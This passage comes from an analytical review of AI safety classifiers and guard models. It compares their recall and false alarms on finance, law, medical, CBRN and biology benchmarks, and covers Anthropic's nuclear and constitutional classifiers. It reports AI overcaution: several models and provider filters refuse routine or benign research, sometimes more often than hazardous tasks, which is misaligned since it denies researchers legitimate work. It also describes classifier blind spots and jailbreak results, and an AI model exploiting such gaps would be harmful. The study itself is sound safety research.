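Kang and colleagues also tested four versions of Llama Guard on items based on Instagram's rules. These items suit the comparison because Meta owns Instagram and writes the rules for both Instagram and Llama Guard. Average F1 over 23 risk categories rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. The largest gains were in categories that earlier versions had barely covered, such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692.

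Common categories improved less consistently. F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth, while harassment and child exploitation showed modest or uneven gains. Kang and colleagues warn of "risk forgetting", in which training on new harms can weaken detection of old ones. This could happen because a model of fixed size has to fit all the categories at once, but a drop of 0.043 in one category is weak evidence for it, especially as Meta also changed the underlying language model and the wording of its policy between versions.

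A newer version of a guard model can be worse in a particular field. On items based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, recall was 10% in the first version, 60% in the second, 25% in the eight-billion-parameter third version and 3% in the fourth. An operator who relies on the model in a particular field therefore has to test it there again after every upgrade.

### Medical queries

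*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found far higher recall for some of the same classifiers in medicine. Its test set has 1,100 harmful queries in 10 equal categories, which range from deliberate overdose to the medical side of chemical and biological weapons. Language models drafted the queries, and reviewers with medical backgrounds rewrote or discarded them. The harmless controls were 1,000 questions from the US medical licensing exam.

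| Classifier | Harmful queries flagged | Recall | Exam questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 1,063 | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 1,044 | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 506 | 46.0% | 0.2% |

The recall column is calculated from the counts. The paper reports recall of 98.5% for ShieldGemma and 97.5% for Granite Guardian, which don't match its counts. It also gives two false positive rates for ShieldGemma, 5.3% in the main text and 1.3% in the appendix. These discrepancies don't change the main result that three small general-purpose guard models caught nearly all of the harmful queries, while OpenAI's endpoint missed more than half.

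The controls are a bigger problem because licensing exam questions typically describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment, so a classifier could separate the two groups by style or topic alone. Harmless questions that toxicologists and emergency doctors ask about poisoning or overdose would be a harder test.

Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training data doesn't cover less direct medical queries well. They also put each filter in front of several language models and measured how often the pair answered unsafely. OpenAI's filter helped least where the model was already fairly safe. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries with or without it. For Qwen2.5 7B, the filter lowered the rate from 20.7% to 18.5%. If the filter's misses had been unrelated to the model's mistakes, blocking 46% of the queries would have cut that rate to about 11%. The filter and the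 model seem to have missed many of the same queries, so the filter added less protection than its recall suggests.

### Why ShieldGemma scores both 0% and 95%

ShieldGemma 2B caught at least 95% of the harmful medical queries but none of PolyGuard's harmful finance and law items. Google's report, *ShieldGemma* (2024), explains much of the gap. The model takes a text and one policy and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates that policy. Google trained it on 10,500 examples of six kinds of harm and concentrated on four: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. The definition of dangerous content includes weapons, terrorism and suicide instructions, so it fits many of the medical queries. None of the six definitions mentions insider trading or forged evidence, so "No" is the correct answer under these policies for most of the finance and law items.

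Scores also depend on how testers run the model. Google gets one overall verdict by scoring a text against every policy and keeping the highest score. A tester who supplies only one policy will miss most of what the other policies cover.

A third benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. ShieldGemma 2B caught just 18.3% of the harmful prompts. Its recall was 58% on CBRN and 52% on physical harm, but below 5% on hate speech and sexual content, which Google had specifically trained it to detect. This test may also have used only ShieldGemma's policy on dangerous content, which would explain the pattern.

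Testers disagree on whether ShieldGemma accepts custom policies. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists it as not supporting custom risk categories. Artificial Analysis classes it among the models that take a policy from the operator, and wrote one broad guideline for it that goes beyond Google's four main policies. Kang and colleagues used each classifier's default configuration. Li and colleagues flagged a query when the probability of "Yes" was above 0.5, but they don't give the wording of the policy.

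Scope can't explain the whole difference between the studies. The policy on dangerous content covers requests about CBRN weapons, yet ShieldGemma caught only 58% of the plainly worded ones in *BELLS-O*, far below its recall on the medical queries. The policy wording or another part of the set-up probably differed, but the published details don't show which.

### How much a threshold or a prompt can change

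ShieldGemma's developers report an "optimal" F1 of 0.825 for the two-billion-parameter model on their own test prompts, using the threshold that gave the best result on those same prompts. An operator must choose a threshold before seeing the traffic, so performance in use may be lower. The best threshold for common abuse may also be too high for a rare hazard if the classifier gives unfamiliar requests lower scores.

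Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of guard models, uses three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts "controversial" as harmful, while loose mode counts it as acceptable. Waibl and colleagues found that the eight-billion-parameter version caught 94.9% of harmful prompts in strict mode and 82.3% in loose mode. The model's outputs were the same in both cases, so the 12.6-point difference in recall came entirely from how the "controversial" label was counted.

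In strict mode, the model flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in that test. But Waibl and colleagues had deliberately left out borderline cases, where a strict setting would cause most of its false alarms. A chemistry teacher's questions, for example, might well fall into the "controversial" group.

The accuracy of general language models used as classifiers also depends on the wording of their instructions. Waibl and colleagues tested four such models with a one-line request to label the prompt, with a longer set of instructions, and with the longer set plus a list of the 11 harm categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 74.5% accurate with the short version and 84.5% with either longer one. GPT-5.2 fell from 93.9% with the short version to 89.8% with the category list. More detailed instructions can therefore lower accuracy, even when they name the exact categories in the test. Comparing models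 under one shared prompt favors the models that prompt suits.

### Published scores for weapons

*BELLS-O* has a separate CBRN category, so it gives the most direct comparison of current guard models on these hazards. The last column shows results from a different test, in which the classifier is given both the request and a harmful answer.

| Classifier | Recall, all harmful prompts | Recall, CBRN requests | Recall, CBRN answers |
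|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 99% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 92.5% | 97% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 89.0% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 87.6% | 98% | 96.8% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 74.1% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 77.4% | 95% |
| Azure Content Safety | 52.9% | 51% | not tested |
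| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 58% | 22% |

Most of these classifiers did better on CBRN than on harm in general. Across all 24 systems, mean recall was 90.5% on CBRN and 73.3% on hate speech, although hate speech is one of the most common categories in training data. Many of the hate speech prompts are statements rather than requests, which may make them harder to judge. Still, these results are further evidence that frequency in training data explains only part of the difference between categories.

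A classifier doesn't seem to need a dedicated CBRN category. NVIDIA's model has 23 categories, including one for guns and illegal weapons but none specifically for CBRN, and it caught 98% of the requests. A classifier doesn't need to be large either. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, caught 99%.

These prompts mostly state a dangerous aim in ordinary words. Waibl and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were technically accurate, because that was outside their expertise. A score of 100% is good evidence about blunt requests from laypeople but little evidence about requests in a specialist's language. With 100 prompts, the score's 95% confidence interval is 96% to 100%.

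Llama Guard 4 scored 77% on requests and 95% on answers, which supports the case for output filters. However, WildGuard did slightly worse on answers than on requests.

A change of language can reduce recall far more than a change of topic. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark in Arabic, includes 63 unsafe responses about indiscriminate weapons. Qwen3Guard caught 87.3% of them, Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3%, and a guard model also called PolyGuard caught 9.5%. Their recall over all kinds of harm was similar or lower, at 89.0%, 23.4% and 6.7%. The two weaker models therefore had trouble with unsafe Arabic responses in general, not just those about weapons, although both did very well on CBRN answers in English.

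More training data may be part of the reason Qwen3Guard did better. *TRACE* lists 1.19 million training samples for it, compared with 514,617 for NVIDIA's model, 86,759 for WildGuard and 10,500 for ShieldGemma. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because WildGuard had higher overall recall than NVIDIA's model in *BELLS-O* with about a sixth of the data.

### How much of this is failed generalization?

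Most of the near-zero scores are probably due to how the classifiers were set up and a mismatch between their scope and the test items. ShieldGemma had no policy covering most of the finance and law items. Azure's filter, which Microsoft seems to have made for detecting abuse, shows a similar pattern. In *BELLS-O*, it caught at least 88% of the prompts about hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and harm to minors, but only 52.9% overall. These tests don't show how either classifier would do in finance with a suitable rule.

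WildGuard and Granite Guardian give a better estimate of how often classifiers fail to generalize, because both apply a broad idea of harm and had high precision in finance and law. WildGuard missed 23% of harmful finance items and 36% of harmful law items, while Granite Guardian missed 14% and 26%. Even these figures probably overstate the failure rate, because some of the rules are narrow professional duties that a general safety policy would reasonably leave out, and rewording the requests may have made some of them ambiguous.

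These items are also less severe than specialist hazards. Filing a misleading document or breaking a disclosure rule can do real damage, but it doesn't cause mass casualties. A company may sensibly let its filter ignore many such breaches, but almost every company would want to block help with a biological weapon. Recall on professional rules, whether good or poor, is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would catch the gravest requests.

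OpenAI's endpoint is the clearest candidate for a real failure. In *BELLS-O*, it caught 88% of plainly worded CBRN requests and 87% of self-harm prompts, so it can detect at least some of the harms in the medical study. Yet it caught only 46% of the medical queries. Medical language can't explain the whole gap, because the two tests differ in more than vocabulary. Still, missing rules are a less convincing explanation here than for ShieldGemma in finance.

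The most encouraging result also comes from the medical study, where Llama Guard 3 1B caught at least 86% of 110 queries about chemical and biological weapons in a medical setting, a category close to a specialist hazard. Li and colleagues don't report each filter's recall on this category, but Llama Guard 3 1B missed 15 queries in the whole study, so it must have caught at least 95 of these 110. It may have recognized only the topic, however.

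## Do safeguards in science respond to the hazard or to the vocabulary?

Safeguards in science respond to both the hazard and the vocabulary, and published tests rarely separate the two cleanly. The best evidence that they respond to vocabulary is that several leading AI systems refuse ordinary biology research at least as often as research whose danger is unstated. However, some models refuse most hazardous questions but answer most harmless ones that contain the same alarming terms.

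Nearly all of these tests count how often a whole AI system refuses requests, and only a few show whether the model or a provider-side filter stopped a request.

### Openly hazardous requests

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 3,000 prompts, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Each prompt takes some knowledge of the field to understand and involves something that an official US, UN or other international standard treats as hazardous. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, gave policy-violating answers to 84.9% and 50.3% of the prompts, respectively. The test covers whole models, so it doesn't show whether a separate harm classifier would have flagged the same prompts.

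A harm classifier did help to build the test, though. A language model wrote new prompts from old ones, three small models answered them, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether the answers were harmful. The team dropped a prompt when none of the small models gave a harmful answer to several variants of it. Dangerous answers that Llama Guard 3 couldn't recognize counted as harmless, so the test probably underrepresents the hazards that a general-purpose classifier handles worst.

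The same selection makes the failure rates look worse. The surviving prompts had mostly drawn harmful answers from weak models already, so the 84.9% figure doesn't estimate how often DeepSeek-R1 would help with hazardous science in general. The set also has no harmless prompts to test for indiscriminate refusal.

*SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 newer models on requests for safety knowledge, such as how to store a material, which a model should answer, and on requests for help that could do harm, which it should refuse. The safety rate on the second kind ranged from 0.16 for Llama 4 to 0.65 for a reasoning version of Grok 4, so even the best model failed on about a third. The models also refused legitimate safety questions to varying degrees.

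Zhu and colleagues sorted the questions on the assumption that a model shouldn't refuse to give information available on public websites or in public datasets. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead rates how hard it would be to combine scattered public facts into the form the answer gives, because the combination can be dangerous even if each fact is harmless. The two teams could therefore disagree about whether the same refusal was a mistake. Zhu and colleagues seem to recognize this difficulty, since they conclude that the safety of a scientific question depends on its context.

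### Harmless questions with the same alarming terms

SciHazard has 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones across 12 disciplines. The harmless questions use the same high-risk terms but ask about defense, detection or emergency response. A safeguard that reacted only to those terms would refuse both sets at about the same rate. These are the results for six of the 19 standard chat models.

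| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% |

Vocabulary alone can't explain the first three rows. The results for the two larger Claude models are much closer to what you'd expect if the terms themselves caused the refusals. Across all 19 models, the correlation between the two refusal rates is only about 0.27, and 15 refused hazardous questions more often than harmless ones.

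The test rules out only the simplest reliance on vocabulary. A model could still do well by learning that questions containing words about detection are usually acceptable, without understanding what the answers would enable someone to do. Language models also wrote the questions and rated how severe the hazards were, and human experts decided the cases where the raters tied or refused to answer.

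A model can answer a hazardous question without giving much help, so a low refusal rate isn't always a failure. Li and colleagues score each response as H × R × (E + N) / 8, where H is the severity of the question from 1 to 5, and R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. E measures how far someone could carry out the answer, and N measures how much it adds to public knowledge, each from 1 to 4. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4 had the lowest average score of the 19 models, at 1.78, while o3 averaged 3.37. This comparison is rough because the models answered different questions. When refusals count as zero, o3 is safer by this measure, averaging 0.60 compared with 1.44 for GPT-5.4.

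### Three levels of biological risk

Some research is acceptable for some people and not for others, so a two-way split between hazardous and harmless doesn't fit it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels instead. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the other 144 for anyone. The tests used ordinary access, so refusing a prompt from either of the first two groups counted as correct.

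The team ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. A response counted as a refusal if the provider's filter blocked it, or if at least two of three language models classified it as lacking what the user had asked for. Generic or evasive answers therefore counted as refusals.

The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, and most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most cautious models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.3%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (78.7%). Sonnet 4.6 also had the highest refusal rate on hazardous prompts, so some of its caution extended to harmless ones.

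The errors on harmless prompts clustered in boundary questions, which are harmless but concern risky subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary from the organization behind the benchmark, describes them as errors of judgment at the edge of risk rather than blanket refusals. That description is fair, but it understates how often the model may refuse boundary questions. Of the 144 harmless prompts, 60 are boundary questions, and Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 harmless prompts. If nearly all of those refusals were on boundary questions, it refused more than half of the boundary questions. A safeguard that relied on vocabulary would make the same errors, because boundary questions share their subject with dangerous ones.

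The experts varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a model couldn't identify the hazardous ones from alarming words alone, but the harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual. A model could therefore do well by refusing requests for practical help and answering requests for an overview. That rule is fairly sensible, since practical instructions are usually more dangerous, but it would also refuse help with ordinary laboratory work.

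Marshall and colleagues found some sign that models distinguish between practical and conceptual prompts. They looked for the main patterns in the models' refusals. The largest, how often a model refused overall, explained 61% of the variation. A second pattern, which explained 10%, tracked how practical or conceptual the prompts were. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

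Vocabulary doesn't explain all of the misses either. For the four models that refused the largest number of hazardous prompts, a single topic, which the team keeps anonymous, accounted for 42% to 45% of their misses. The experts had varied the wording within each topic, so the safeguards probably lacked coverage of the topic itself.

### Changes within three months

On July 2, 2026, the team repeated the test on four models they had first tested earlier that spring.

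| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | Hazardous prompts refused, July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The prompts and the scoring were the same in both runs, so the companies had probably changed their safeguards. Results on the harmless prompts differed by at most about two percentage points.

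In the first run, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter that the test could detect, but in July almost all of them did. Google seems to have added a provider-side filter that raised refusal of hazardous prompts by 28 points with almost no effect on harmless ones. This is the best evidence in these studies that a filter can tell dangerous biology from harmless biology, although the two sets of prompts also differed in style, which may have made that easier.

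Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's filter, did worse. The best of them in the original test refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts.

### When the request doesn't state the hazard

BioTIER uses direct requests for dangerous information. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, where the request's text does not state the hazard. Their benchmark has 46 hazardous tasks of this kind and 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. They ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each pairing a language model with software that lets it work through a task in several steps.

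Nearly all the configurations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Configurations that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91.

Most refusals came from provider-side filters, which the team identified from the messages and codes providers return when they block a request. In a typical case, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. These results are therefore closer to a test of harm classifiers than most refusal counts are.

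Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to surface text. The filters often blocked routine tasks, which contain many terms that a safeguard might associate with danger, but let through most of the hazardous tasks, whose wording doesn't make the danger explicit. Researchers have measured a similar reliance on surface cues in small classifiers, but the correlation here is weaker evidence for the inference than it appears.

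### What else could produce the correlation

Differences in strictness would produce a high correlation even if the filters were good. Suppose three companies used the same filter with different thresholds.

| Threshold | Hazardous tasks blocked | Routine tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 40% |
| Medium | 70% | 15% |
| Lenient | 40% | 3% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.95, even though this hypothetical filter separates the two sets well at every threshold. Overall strictness was also the largest difference between models in BioTIER, so it probably explains much of the 0.91 correlation.

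The comparison within each configuration is better evidence. A filter that recognized the hazards should block hazardous tasks more often than routine ones, but nearly all of these blocked routine tasks more often. However, a filter given only the request can't detect a danger that the request doesn't reveal, so the misses may reflect missing information rather than a failure to recognize hazards.

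The blocks on routine tasks are more telling, but they have two possible explanations. The filters may have misclassified harmless work as dangerous because of its vocabulary, or the providers may have decided to block certain kinds of research for general users, whatever the purpose. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that providers may reasonably choose different levels of strictness. The gap between refusals of routine tasks and refusals of hazardous ones grew with the biosafety level of the work, from level 1 to level 3. This fits both explanations, since work at higher levels tends to involve more alarming terms and more real risk.

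### How far the small samples limit the result

If the 16 configurations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.91 would run from about 0.75 to 0.97. They aren't, because they use ten models from four providers, and half of the configurations use Anthropic's models. Two configurations from the same provider probably share a filter, so testing both comes close to measuring the same thing twice. In the worst case, there are effectively only four observations, and the interval would run from about −0.4 to almost 1.

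The small number of tasks also limits these results. If a configuration refused about half of each set, the difference between its two refusal rates would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Running each task three times reduces noise from inconsistent answers but doesn't add new kinds of task. The higher refusal rate for routine work is more convincing than any one comparison because it recurs across providers, though every provider was tested on the same 107 tasks.

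The claim that reasoning helps is based on an even smaller sample. In a second version of the test, the models judged whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. If the percentages cover all 138 runs per configuration, that is 20 to 27 correct refusals instead of 18.

The models also refused more legitimate work when they had to judge it first. In one GPT-5.5 configuration, the model itself refused 20% of the routine tasks, compared with the 4% reported for GPT-5.5 when it only had to do them. Asking the model to look for danger may have lowered its threshold for refusing without making it better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones. Wintermute and colleagues call the result preliminary because the filters blocked so many runs before the model could reason about them.

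### The same tasks without the rest of the system

Tests of whole systems can't show how well a harm classifier works by itself. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* comes closer to measuring this. LatchBio, a company whose staff helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, gave six guard models 33 of the benchmark's hazardous tasks and 40 of its routine ones. Each model received both the request and the material that went with it.

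| Guard model | Hazardous tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, most aggressive threshold | 24% | Over 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Three of these four guards flagged routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard caught nearly all the plainly worded CBRN requests in Waibl and colleagues' test.

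Llama Guard 4 looks better, with a gap of 21 points, but the sample is so small that the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 40. It also applied its indiscriminate weapons category 34 times to routine tasks and only three times to hazardous ones. It flagged most of the real hazards under unrelated categories, so its recall doesn't show that it recognized them.

Shieldstral gives a continuous score, so every threshold can be checked at once. If you picked one hazardous task and one routine task at random, the hazardous one would score higher only 41% of the time. With 73 tasks, this isn't clearly worse than the 50% expected by chance, but it is far below what an operator would need. The model did much better on its developers' own test of unfamiliar policies.

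Vocabulary explains the false alarms fairly well. The routine tasks that most guards flagged all contained the name of a well-known disease or hazard, although the work was defensive or basic research. LatchBio suggests that the guards learned to associate these names with danger from their training text. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the names in a task.

Results from gpt-oss-safeguard, the one guard that shows its reasoning, are another reason to doubt that more reasoning is enough. Its reasoning tended to be longer when it judged a task harmful, whether or not that verdict was correct. On hazardous tasks, the median length was 343 words when it was right and 141 when it was wrong. On routine tasks, the median was 202 words when it was right and 321 when it was wrong.

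### Changing only the target

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the missing experiment. It contains 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. Within each set, the task stays the same but the biological target changes. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, one from a more dangerous organism in the borderline version, and one under the strictest controls in the dual-use version. The researchers ran each of the 141 prompts five times on 19 models.

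The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Weidener and colleagues argue that ranking the models by this rate alone puts them in the wrong order, because a model can reach a high rate by refusing everything. They use Youden's J instead, which is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A J of 1 means a model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign prompt, and a J of 0 means it refuses both at the same rate.

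| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses the most but barely distinguishes between the versions. Grok 4.20 is only seventh in overall refusal but has the highest J. Overall refusal rose by 16 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, but this does not show an improvement in safety, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and all of the increase was in benign and borderline prompts.

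A high J can show that a safeguard is sensitive to the target, but not that it detects what makes the target dangerous. Because the versions differ mainly in the target, a simple filter with a list of controlled names could reach a J of 1. At least one published dual-use prompt even mentions the target's regulated status.

It isn't obvious that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts either, because they still have a legitimate research purpose. Designing a protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be a step toward a treatment. Weidener and colleagues wrote a separate set of 15 prompts with a clearly harmful aim and no defensive purpose. The public results page, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, calculates J from those prompts instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of them, and its J is 0.92 when calculated this way, compared with 0.13 when calculated from the dual-use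 prompts.

J also weights a percentage point of missed harm the same as a percentage point of false refusals. A company worried about mass casualties might accept many false refusals to avoid one miss, and could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6 to Grok 4.20 even though Opus 4.6 has a lower J. It would have less reason to prefer Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6, since Opus 4.7 refused far more harmless prompts and caught no more of the dual-use ones.

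The benign prompts offer some evidence that safeguards respond to more than names. The targets are all ordinary human proteins, yet Anthropic's models refused from 10% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the type of task. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the eight task types in advance by how directly someone could act on the answer, and refusal rates rose closely with that ranking (rank correlation 0.976). The safeguards seem to respond to what a person is trying to do, even if they misclassify whether it is dangerous. But there are only eight task types, and each has its own vocabulary, which may also explain the differences in refusal.

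### Why the tests disagree about over-refusal

BioTIER suggests that few systems refuse legitimate science, but BioSecBench-Refusal suggests that many do. They differ partly because they tested different models. BioTIER's 52 models include many older and more permissive ones, while the 16 configurations in BioSecBench-Refusal all come from four large providers that use filters.

But results for the same model also vary widely between tests.

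| Model | Harmless prompts refused, BioTIER | Harmless prompts refused, RefusalBench | Harmless questions refused, SciHazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 3.8% | 22.8% |

The results probably differ mainly because the benchmarks use different types of request. Most of BioTIER's harmless prompts are requests for explanations, and 84 of the 144 are on subjects well away from the boundary. RefusalBench contains requests for practical help with protein design, SciHazard deliberately reuses alarming terms, and BioSecBench-Refusal contains requests for whole pieces of research. A safeguard that blocks practical work on sensitive subjects would do well on BioTIER and badly on the other three.

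Longer tasks also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of messages at random, a task with 30 messages would have a 26% chance of being stopped. This probably isn't the main cause of the blocks in BioSecBench-Refusal, because most of them came before the model had begun to reason about the task. RefusalBench also found high rates of over-refusal with single questions.

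The tests also define over-refusal differently. BioTIER counts a refusal as correct on its middle group of 149 prompts, which contains dual-use research that a company might allow for verified scientists. BioSecBench-Refusal takes its routine tasks from published research, some of it similarly dual-use, and counts refusals of those tasks as hindering science. A filter that blocks the same kind of work in both tests could therefore look well calibrated in one and overcautious in the other.

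Better recognition of hazards wouldn't settle this disagreement, because a virologist and a stranger could send the same request, and a classifier that reads only the text can't reliably tell them apart. Marshall and colleagues recommend giving verified researchers access to the middle group, but they note that companies would have to deal with shared credentials and that verifying identity doesn't establish intent.

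## Do classifiers built for one field do better?

Classifiers built for one field beat general-purpose ones on the hazards their developers wrote rules for, at least in the developers' own tests. They also wrongly flag a lot of difficult but harmless science. The published tests rarely cover hazards that the rules leave out.

When developers build a classifier for one field, they can generate as many examples of a rare hazard as they like and have specialists decide what counts as dangerous. This removes two of the obstacles that general classifiers face, but it doesn't help with a hazard that everyone involved overlooks.

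### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described its aim as telling a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. NNSA staff had been probing Claude models since April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and their findings shaped the classifier.

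The agency gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that separate possible weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with a private company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used example prompts from the agency to generate test prompts, some concerning and some benign. More than 300 were generated, and none came from real users, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. NNSA staff checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

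This approach involves specialists in defining harm and labeling the data, where general classifiers seem weakest. The people who checked the labels worked for the agency that maintains the weapons.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Anthropic doesn't report whether it also used these prompts to refine the classifier. If it did, the scores are probably a little too high. The same agency supplied the indicators and the example prompts, so the test couldn't reveal a danger missing from both.

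Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic, and it soon raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

This is distribution shift caused by the news. The test set contained benign prompts, but apparently too few like these, so the false positive rate of zero didn't carry over to real traffic. The error also resembles those on BioTIER's boundary questions.

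In deployment, the classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who sent them as part of their routine work and didn't know the classifier was running. Anthropic gives no count, though, and nobody can measure recall on real traffic without knowing which harmful conversations the classifier missed.

### Heidy Khlaaf's objection

According to the AI Now Institute, its chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

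Her argument also limits what the agency's probing could show. If a model never learned a secret, experts' failure to extract it doesn't show whether the model's safeguards work.

One reply is that the classifier could recognize a worrying conversation even if Claude had nothing useful to contribute, because the risk indicators came from the agency's experts. Learning that someone is trying to develop a weapon has some value in itself. A model might also help such a person without knowing any secrets, by combining scattered public facts. SciHazard's scoring accounts for this danger.

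These replies show that the classifier could be useful, but not how useful it is. The 94.8% detection rate measures how well the classifier sorts conversations. The harm it prevents depends on what Claude would otherwise have supplied, which the test didn't measure. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that the classifier makes Claude much safer, and weaker against the claim that it recognizes nuclear weapons conversations.

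### A written policy and synthetic examples

The NNSA project needed a government agency and more than a year of work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, describes a less labor-intensive approach in which language models produce the training data from a written policy.

The policy, which the team calls a constitution, lists forbidden and permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and weaponizing restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and common medications. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The team then creates many variations of each text and adds ordinary harmless conversations.

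They train two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

The team tested the system on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its safeguards. With the classifiers, the system blocked over 95% of attempts in styles absent from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The team had chosen thresholds to maximize detection on its own dataset of attempts, which probably inflated the 95% figure.

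The same study contains a rare direct comparison between specialist and general classifiers. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, written instructions for spotting chemical weapons content, and in one version added 32 examples from the training data. The specialist classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more attempts and caused fewer extra refusals on ordinary traffic. Training on the field therefore seems to work better than just stating the rule, at least when the training data covers the rule thoroughly.

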